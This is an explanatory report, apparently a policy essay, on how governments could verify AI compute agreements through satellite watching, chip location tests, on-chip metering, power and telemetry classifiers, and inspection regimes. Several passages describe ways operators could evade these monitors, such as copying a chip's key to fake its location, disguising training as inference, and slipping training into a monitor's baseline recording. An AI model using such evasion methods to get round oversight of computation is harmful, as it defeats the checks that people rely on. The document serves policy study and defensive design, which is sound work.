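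The main obstacle to running a training cluster underwater is repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and technicians fix many of them by hand. Spare equipment could make up for some of these faults, but it would be expensive.

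An underwater site would also be easiest to notice before it opened. Of the about 60 ships in the world that can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables it would need. Ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can find ships that switch them off. On land, Horinger's first building began operating 20 months after workers started clearing the site. A government watching from the start would have had those 20 months to ask what the building was for. It would not have that opportunity with sites finished before it began watching.

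### Satellites and spies under a treaty

Arms-control treaties call a state's own satellites and other monitoring systems its "national technical means". Under their 1972 arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these systems to check each other's missiles. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for methods that need little or no access from the state under suspicion.

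This worked for missile silos because they were fixed and recognisable, and each held one missile. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so when later treaties limited warheads, the two sides added inspections on the ground. Satellites canncount the chips inside a data centre either, but governments could still make the same promise not to conceal. If an AI agreement forbade covering cooling equipment or closing off the area around a site, a state that did either would give the others grounds to demand an explanation, even if they did not know how many chips were inside.

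Intelligence services have other sources, including informants, intercepted messages and the finances of front companies. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the size of the largest site a state could hide depends on what these services can achieve by combining their methods, which is not clear from public evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Large projects are more exposed to these methods because they involve more builders, suppliers and engineers who might talk.

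Secret intelligence is harder to use in a dispute between states than commercial satellite images, which any government can buy for itself. A government that learned of a site from an informant might be unable to show its evidence without endangering that person, and the accused state could deny the accusation. An informant's report can still be useful if it tells analysts which building to photograph.

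### Users and workloads

Epoch AI can estimate the Ulanqab site's power and type of chip from outside, but says only that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. According to Everlyn and colleagues, ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it, often from landlords that publish little because they have never been listed on a stock exchange. Chinese companies also rent data centres abroad, so a map of sites in China would not show all the computing power they can use.

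Cooling fans run whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions (inference), so seeing them run doesn't show which kind of work is being done. Company documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both. VNET, which runs the Ulanqab campus, has said that the campus handles work related to training, but an outside observer cannot check this.

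## Chips that report where they are

Satellite images can show a building, but not whether a particular chip is inside it. Location verification can provide some of that evidence by timing the chip's reply to a message sent over the internet, which limits how far the chip can be from the sender. It does not rely on GPS, because GPS signals barely reach inside a data centre and anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them.

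### How a delay limits the distance

The test has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, or landmark, sends the chip a random number. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature against its record of that chip, so another device cannot answer unless it has the key.
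4. The server converts the time between question and answer into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step works because no signal outruns light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the server halves the result:

greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

10 ms × 300 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels more slowly in glass, so *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses a speed of about 200 km per millisecond for optical fibre, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. This lower limit is reasonable for ordinary internet traffic. But a smuggler could send the chip's response by radio most of the way, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so only the 1,500 km limit is certain.

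For a landmark in Singapore, the nearest likely site for a Chinese data centre is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away. A response from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so a chip that responds in 10 is not in China, wherever exactly it is. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a response in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

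An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. A slow answer may only mean that the network was busy or that the owner held the answer back. A government can therefore prove that a chip is near a server in Malaysia, but it cannot use the delay to prove that a chip is in China. At most, it learns that the owner has not shown the chip to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

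Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. If the system uses the delays to estimate the chip's most likely position, an owner can shift the estimate by delaying some answers more than others. If the system instead treats each delay only as an upper limit on the chip's distance, added delays make the circles larger but cannot push the true location outside them.

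### Accuracy and cost

Computer scientists had already used network delays to check website visitors' locations. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They judged that the test could work with software alone, and IAPS estimated that setting up the system and maintaining it for several years would likely cost under $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* has since reported a working demonstration on H100s, chips that Nvidia did not design for this purpose.

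Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location checks based on signal delay are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km through fibre and back. To achieve that accuracy, the system's operator would need a landmark in the same city as the chip and almost no unexplained delay, since each extra millisecond adds 100 to 150 km to the estimated distance.

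An accuracy of 32 km is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, where many data centres are being built just across a narrow strait. It is also too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and inspectors enforcing a training limit would need to know which building a chip is in. They could put a landmark inside each declared site, but over such short distances the time the chip takes to sign its answer would make up far more of the measured delay than the signal's travel time.

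False alarms are another difficulty, and *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* warns that they could be frequent. The server can ask repeatedly and keep the fastest answer, because delays only add time. This removes the effect of brief congestion but not of a permanently slow route. Chips also break down and go offline. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed a check for innocent reasons, officials would have 1,000 cases to explain. They could use the pattern of failures to decide where to inspect, since 1,000 failures scattered over fifty sites look like ordinary faults, while 1,000 at one site on the same day would justify a visit.

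*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026), the fullest assessment so far, compares on-site inspections with mail-in checks, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. It judges whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three researchers, says in an interview that only on-site inspections and the delay test met all four criteria (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and on-site inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the delay test in any of them.

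Using so many scenarios makes the ranking fairly robust, but it does not show how many smuggled chips a real system would catch. CSET expects the test to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It still wants inspectors to follow up the leads, and it thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built software to locate its chips. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a news report from before the software's release, described it as an optional update that Nvidia had demonstrated privately. The software would use the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data on a chip even from the person operating the machine. It would estimate a chip's rough location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can.

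Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (compute providers that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool to show American auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, although some of those chips are not Nvidia's.

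Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and did not say which chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. The tool relies on attestation (signed self-reporting), which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200s that the United States has agreed to license for China belong to an earlier generation, so they lack this support. The demonstration on H100s suggests that older chips could take part if Nvidia supported them.

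Nvidia also has an interest in the result, since it sells the chips and runs the servers that would check them. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) run the servers instead. The proposal would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's own records reportedly failed when chips were resold.

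### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Later drafts give the Commerce Department considerable freedom over the method. The August 2025 text by Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, lists these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
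- periodic certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States, or from a subsidiary, that it still controls all its chips;
- delay tests using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary decides can establish the location "with significant confidence".

These options would give a government different kinds of evidence. An audit lets someone see the chips in person, but only on the day of the visit. A certificate is a company report like those governments already receive, though the company would have to show that its control of the chips is continuous and secure. Only the delay test gets evidence from the chip itself, and it can be run every day.

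The August draft also allowed the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. The record would not cover the much larger number of chips that stay in the United States. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands without permission or been tampered with.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill's inspections are still "periodic", so an operator with enough warning could move the evidence before inspectors arrived. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, compares this unfavourably with nuclear inspections. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and lets it choose which one. The department could comply by ordering only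 inspections, without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark server.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

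Foster's account became easier to believe on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some of its customers. The association's statement may still be partly right. Measuring a delay on a cooperative customer's chip is clearly feasible, but nobody has tested the method on millions of chips, some of them owned by smugglers.

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. On 9 December The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, and that the House's final version included the Act as one of three export-control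 measures. The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a different chip measure from the annual defence bill. If the Act becomes law this month with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until about December 2027 to impose the requirement.

Foster plans to propose a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This could stop a chip from working, whereas a delay test can only locate it.

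### Would the test make chips less secure?

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that the mandate would give hackers more points at which to try to break in. The risk is plausible, because every covered data centre abroad might have to run software that answers messages from outside, and a flaw in that software could affect all of them at once. The paper also argues that putting the Act into the defence bill has cut short the debate.

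Critics have also compared the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read people's messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that location verification needs no such access. The Fund is right about the message itself, because a signed random number contains no information about the customer's data or model. The software that sends the message could still have flaws.

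The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering to report. That is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 draft, which would have let Commerce keep its own record of the location and user of every exported chip. The record would help enforce safety rules, but it would also be a target for spies.

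### Whether foreign buyers would accept it

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether American technology would keep the world's trust if it came with such controls. China reacted before the Act had become law. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

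Buyers may worry less about a location test than about what it could lead to, such as geofencing, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as limiting a chip's behaviour inside and outside set boundaries. The August 2025 draft of the Act only partly addressed this worry, because it would not oblige the Secretary to demand geofencing or a kill switch but would not forbid it either. The draft also told the Secretary to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" and, within two years of finishing the study, to require any improvements it identified.

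Supporters answer that buyers would get something in return. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location verification, BIS has to choose between protecting American technology and promoting its use abroad. The draft made the same argument, offering the prospect of faster and larger shipments to more countries. A provider in Malaysia might well accept a daily test in exchange for chips it could not otherwise buy. The bargain offers much less to China, because American export rules are meant to keep it from getting the best chips at all.

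A safety agreement between the two countries would therefore need a different arrangement, because neither government would have much reason to trust landmarks run by the other side's chip company. The governments could run the landmarks jointly, and they would need Huawei to build an equivalent feature into its chips. The physics would work equally well for both sides, but each would still depend on secret keys from manufacturers it distrusts.

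### Stolen keys and chips already sold

Timing the reply locates a chip only if no other device has its key. If a smuggler extracted the key, copied it into a small device in Malaysia and shipped the chip to China, the device would answer the landmark promptly, and the chip would pass every test while working thousands of kilometres away. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key.

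One proposal is to recognise each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of by a stored key. In small tests, this method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. Telling a few chips apart in a laboratory is much easier than telling apart millions of chips that age, run at different temperatures and belong to people who may want to interfere with the test. For now, a delay test is probably enough to hinder a commercial smuggler but not to stop a government with the resources to take chips apart.

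Chips that have already been smuggled are a more immediate problem. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these were all H100s running in one cluster at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. Their owners have no reason to install Nvidia's software. Honest owners of older chips could still use a delay test to account for them, so officials would have fewer chips to look for.

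A chip's location also does not identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. More precise timing measurements would not distinguish these uses, since the chip is in the same place in both cases. Officials would still have to ask the provider who the customer is.

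### Counting operations on the chip

To enforce a training limit, a government would ideally learn from the chips how many operations they had performed. This is on-chip metering, one of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026, which grades each one by its best publicly documented version:

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Compute providers' billing records; rough monitoring of power use |
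| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Know-your-customer checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | On-chip metering |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | None of the methods discussed here |

By these definitions, the H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence put delay-based location verification in the highest grade, at least where the owner cooperates. Metering is much less mature, although the H100 already has counters that record its operations, memory accesses and power consumption. Reading them out would be the cheapest form of metering, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware (its built-in software). Ansari considers this method the weakest option against someone who intends to cheat.

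Another design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would use less than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or less than 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no sealed casing protects them.

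A third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of blocks, but if that enclosure fails, the whole system fails. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

If chips had reliable meters, a government could measure a run's compute by adding up the readings, without knowing anything about the model. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, for example, takes an average of 10^21 operations per chip. The total would include inference as well as training.

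No design is likely to withstand a determined state that owns the chips and has years to study them. Ansari therefore sets a lower standard, modelled on nuclear inspections, under which the hardware should show whether someone has tampered with it, even if it cannot stop them. A broken seal is useful evidence only if an inspector can get into the data centre to see it.

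## Checking what a data centre is running

A data centre looks the same to a visiting inspector whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. To find out which, someone has to take measurements from the machines or read the records they produce. Compute providers already do much of this for their own purposes, and a government can ask for the results. Checking data centres in a rival country is much harder, because the provider, the developer and the chip maker may all be helping to hide what is running.

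### What compute providers already know

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines the records that providers keep for billing and finding faults, and draws on interviews with six providers. A provider knows how many chips of each type a customer has rented and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify this, because the provider controls the machines. Providers also record how much power a cluster draws and how much data its machines exchange, and some record how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

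A provider can calculate the most computation each customer could use for training from the billing record alone. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 29 days cannot exceed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a provider enforcing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could ignore that customer. Heim and colleagues advise providers to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. This could expose compute structuring when a developer moves a run from one provider to the next, because each provider would still see the rate of a large run.

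The other records help with workload classification, inferring from outside signals whether the chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant level. The machines exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet, whereas a service that answers users constantly exchanges data with them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers what they are running, compare the answers with an automatic classification, and investigate any mismatch.

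In 2024 there was little evidence that this would work. Classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy in telling types of AI model apart, but researchers had tested them on a few kinds of hardware, using mostly jobs they ran themselves. An error rate of 5% could also be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Telling training from inference

Researchers have since run experiments on this question, and in some they tried to disguise the training. The largest experiment, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The researchers collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It labelled about 3% of the other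 work as training, so a provider that checked 100,000 chips one at a time while they served customers might get 3,000 false alarms per round. The largest machine in the experiment had eight GPUs.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. The classifier detected an average of 92% of the training hidden by types of disguise it had not seen before. The hardest disguise cut this to 43%. Its designers had studied the classifier's weaknesses, and they mixed inference with brief training of a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

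Software on the host machine reads these values. A customer renting the chips cannot change the readings, but the chips' owner can fake them or replay readings recorded during innocent work. The method therefore suits a provider checking its customers. A government checking the provider would need chips that prevent their owner from tampering with the readings.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step.

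Four disguises slowed training by 28–69%. The classifier still caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even though it had no earlier examples of the disguise being tested. Under the fourth, in which the operator mixed LoRA with inference, it caught only 48–88%. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised detection to at least 98%.

A government cannot collect examples of every way of disguising prohibited work in advance. Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, monitors on 100,000 chips would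 raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Officials would then have to look for times when monitors on many chips raised alarms together.

The monitor also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not have known anything was wrong.

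Measuring a whole building would take far fewer sensors. During a large training run, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this pattern to identify at least 96% of undisguised training in simulations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their method needed five minutes of data from a meter taking at least two readings a second.

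The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. Small training experiments suggested that the operator would also need 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but none come from a real data centre. The main simulations assume that the building's power equipment passes the rhythm on unchanged. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

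Ansari warns that the difference between training and inference may fade. In some training methods, the model generates its own training data, so part of the training run is inference.

### Six layers of evidence about a rival

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers how states could check one another's use of thousands of chips over several months. It divides the task into four questions: whether the declared work took place as declared, whether that work obeys the rules, whether the declared clusters are doing anything else, and whether there are undeclared clusters. A state that wants to cheat will do so in whichever of these areas inspectors are worst at checking. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

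The most detailed evidence would come from *security features inside the AI chips*. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. Confidential computing could then let the two sides run an agreed test on the model without revealing their secrets to each other. All this depends on chips that the other side may have designed and manufactured. Such security features also have a mixed record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten counted five times as many leading AI chips.

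*Network taps* are separate devices that copy samples of the data passing between chips so analysts can check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Both sides would have to examine the design, and the host would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or hand over the key. The links between neighbouring chips carry about a terabyte a second and often use proprietary technology, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less, and even there a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. No one has yet solved the problem of determining from the captured traffic whether the cluster ran only the declared program.

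The third layer is *physical sensors* that measure quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. They show how hard the chips are working without relying on anything the chips report. Inspectors first confirm the declared work by rerunning samples of it on chips they trust, then check whether that work accounts for all the activity the sensors recorded. Power is an imprecise guide to computation, because a chip may run at less than 1% of its top speed on one job and around 90% on another. The host could also bypass the meter with a hidden cable. The current-probe experiments are early tests of this layer, on one chip at a time.

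The remaining layers depend on people. A *whistleblower programme* is promising because so many people work on large models. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues assume that the state may be watching its employees' phones and computers, so they would have staff visit an office that the inspecting side controls, where they could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew. Everyone would visit for the same length of time so that nobody could tell who had talked. Rewards could help, as they do in finance, where the US securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. A state could respond by giving the forbidden work to a small, loyal group that knows little about the rest of the project.

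Interviews could reveal what staff are trying to hide, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other under questioning. Nobody knows how often this would work against well-prepared staff. Better lie detectors would help, but the paper advises against developing them because governments could abuse them.

*National intelligence services* don't need the other side's permission to gather information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. But weaker states would have to rely on stronger ones for this intelligence.

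The three human layers also protect the technical ones, since altering a chip design or tampering with a sensor requires engineers, who might reveal it. The human layers could also start soonest. But they weaken as AI takes over more of AI development, because fewer people need to know about a project.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Inspectors could learn a great deal from a developer's code, data and model weights, but few governments would let a rival read them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) proposes a way to check this material without handing it over. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including fast algorithmic progress and secret military uses of AI.

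The scheme uses cryptographic commitments, which work like fingerprints of data. A device computes a short string from a file that does not reveal the file's contents but will no longer match if anyone changes the file. Simple devices in the data centre's network would compute fingerprints of all the traffic and send only these to the other side, while the host would keep the data.

Later, the host would bring the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Its computers would confirm that the fingerprints matched and run the agreed tests, and only the results would leave the building. The inspecting side could keep its test questions secret as well, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers while the host controls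 everything that goes out.

A second version of the scheme produces the fingerprints using the confidential computing features already in some AI chips. This would be faster to introduce, but Nvidia did not design the H100 generation's version of the feature to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The network devices used in the first version could be much simpler than AI chips, so older factories could make them under joint supervision and both sides could take samples apart. Harack and colleagues suggest using both versions at once, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system.

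### One training run, from declaration to verdict

No state has yet checked another in this way, but the two proposals are detailed enough to show how a check might work. Suppose two rival states agree that developers must declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP and have the model tested before release. A developer in one of them plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which will take 29 days at 40% utilisation.

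Before a data centre starts operating, inspectors from the other country compare the building with its plans, count the chips and look for hidden rooms, cables and generators. They also install network devices, power sensors and cameras in sealed cases. Before installation, the host country's engineers dismantle a random sample of the devices to check for hidden transmitters.

The developer then declares the program, training data, chips and schedule, but hands over only fingerprints of the program and data. During the run, it saves the model's state at regular intervals, say 1,000 times in total, and hands over a fingerprint of each saved copy.

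After the run, the inspectors choose 30 of the 1,000 intervals at random. For each one, the joint facility repeats the training from the saved copy at the start and checks whether the result matches the next copy. As with the chip register, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of exposing the fraud if a tenth of the intervals are false. This repeats 3% of the run, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 5,000 H100s about 17 days.

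The results will not match exactly, because different types of chip, and even the same chip on different runs, can produce slightly different numbers. In some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. A greater danger is that the developer might construct a false training history that passes the test. To make this harder, inspectors can require the starting parameters and the order of the data to be random in a way they can verify. They can also test whether each saved copy retains traces of the data it has just processed, as a genuine copy should. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. The data order also cannot be fixed in advance when the model generates its own training data during the run, as in some forms of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

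The inspectors also need to know whether the chips did anything else. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, they assume that the developer worked as efficiently as possible and calculate how much chip time the declared run needed. If 50% is the best achievable utilisation, the calculation is:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (operations per chip per hour × best utilisation)

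10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 56 million chip-hours

But 100,000 chips working for 29 days provide about 70 million chip-hours, so a fifth of them, about 14 million, are unexplained. The developer may have achieved 40% utilisation instead of 50%, or it may have carried out a second, undeclared training run. At 40% utilisation, 14 million chip-hours would be enough for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold in the agreement. The inspectors could check the power recordings from the period for work that did not fit the declaration, or ask the engineers who ran the cluster.

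Finally, the joint facility tests the model for dangerous abilities and reports whether it passed. In a stricter variant from Harack and colleagues, the weights are locked with one key from each side when they leave the training cluster, and the developer cannot use the model until the inspecting side releases its key.

If every check matches the declaration, the inspectors can accept it. If the missing fifth remains unexplained, they have grounds for suspicion but not proof. Baker and colleagues list responses for such cases, from mildest to most severe: ask for clarification, investigate one part of the site, demand closer monitoring, demand a temporary halt, or impose a partial penalty.

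### What nuclear inspections show

The scheme needs foreign inspectors inside some of the host's most valuable buildings. Under START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia told each other where their nuclear bases were, and each side's inspectors could select a missile at one of the other's bases and count its warheads. The host could keep the warheads under covers, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. Secrecy at a military site therefore need not rule out inspection, provided that the procedure reveals only what the treaty requires.

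Data-centre inspectors could borrow several practices from nuclear inspection. Staff from the host country accompany nuclear inspectors everywhere. The IAEA reads its cameras and instruments on site instead of receiving the data over a network, and it checks new facilities during construction for hidden rooms and pipes. Harack and colleagues expect data-centre inspections to be intensive at first. Afterwards, inspectors would return at random, when the other side demanded a visit, or when the operator wanted to change the hardware. Visits for hardware changes could be frequent, because parts often fail in large clusters.

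The comparison with START is weaker for checking what chips compute than for counting them. Counting chips is like counting warheads, and START is good evidence that rivals might accept it. But unlike a warhead, a cluster can change its use between two visits, for example from weather forecasting to training a forbidden model. Checking what the chips compute is closer to asking what a military headquarters is planning, which START inspectors had no right to do.

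This matters most for data centres that armed forces use. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the equipment. For armed forces that will not reveal a data centre's location, they suggest studying data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them. Monitoring the containers afterwards would be risky, because a sensor that recorded the exact time of a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse could help an enemy locate them. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI inside weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

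### What exists and what it would cost

| Part of the system | Stage reached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' billing, power and network records | In everyday use | Protection against a dishonest provider |
| Classification from the chips' own readings | Tested on up to eight GPUs together | Readings that the owner cannot falsify |
| Current probes | Tested on a single H200 | Tests on clusters and other chips |
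| Power meter for a whole building | Simulated | Tests at a real data centre |
| Confidential computing | On sale | Security against a hostile state |
| Network devices that compute fingerprints | Proposed | Development and large-scale testing |
| Jointly guarded data centre | Proposed | A design secure against every party |
| Whistleblower programmes | Long established in other fields | Evidence that they work against a state |

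In a small trial, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests in private. The trial showed that willing partners can use the method, but using it between rival states would be much harder.

Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install separate verification devices in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside AI chips would take several years to design and then spread through the world's stock of chips. For the whole system, they estimate "a few years" if governments make a serious effort. The estimate of several months looks optimistic for rival states. Baker and colleagues point out that precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which means both sides would have to vet millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

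Neither paper gives a total price. Funding for the research has been tiny by the standards of an industry in which the hardware for Colossus alone cost $7 billion. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of such devices, and another $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

### Why each side might refuse

The host's main fear would be theft, and more detailed sensors increase that risk. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an AI chip even when confidential computing is switched on. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings a second. Their classifier did almost as well with about 39,000 a second, but that is still far more than 1,000. A building meter that takes two readings a second would reveal far less, though so far it has detected training only in simulations. States could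 agree to analyse the detailed readings only inside the joint facility, but the facility would then hold even more secrets.

That facility would be a prime target for spies. According to Harack and colleagues, experts do not believe that any civilian AI data centre can withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. The host country might also seize the facility if the agreement collapsed. Developers would also object to the two-key lock, because a rival government could hold up a finished model by withholding its key. Harack and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives developers a reason to settle open questions quickly.

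China would have to trust security features in American chips, though its regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20. American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Either government could ease some of the other's doubts by disclosing its companies' chip designs, but those designs are among the companies' most valuable secrets.

The inspecting side could refuse because the checks leave too much room for cheating. In the example, a fifth of the chip time at a site with 100,000 H100s was unexplained. At a site the size of Colossus 2, a fifth of the chip time would equal that of 295,000 H100s, enough for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

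## Training one model across many sites

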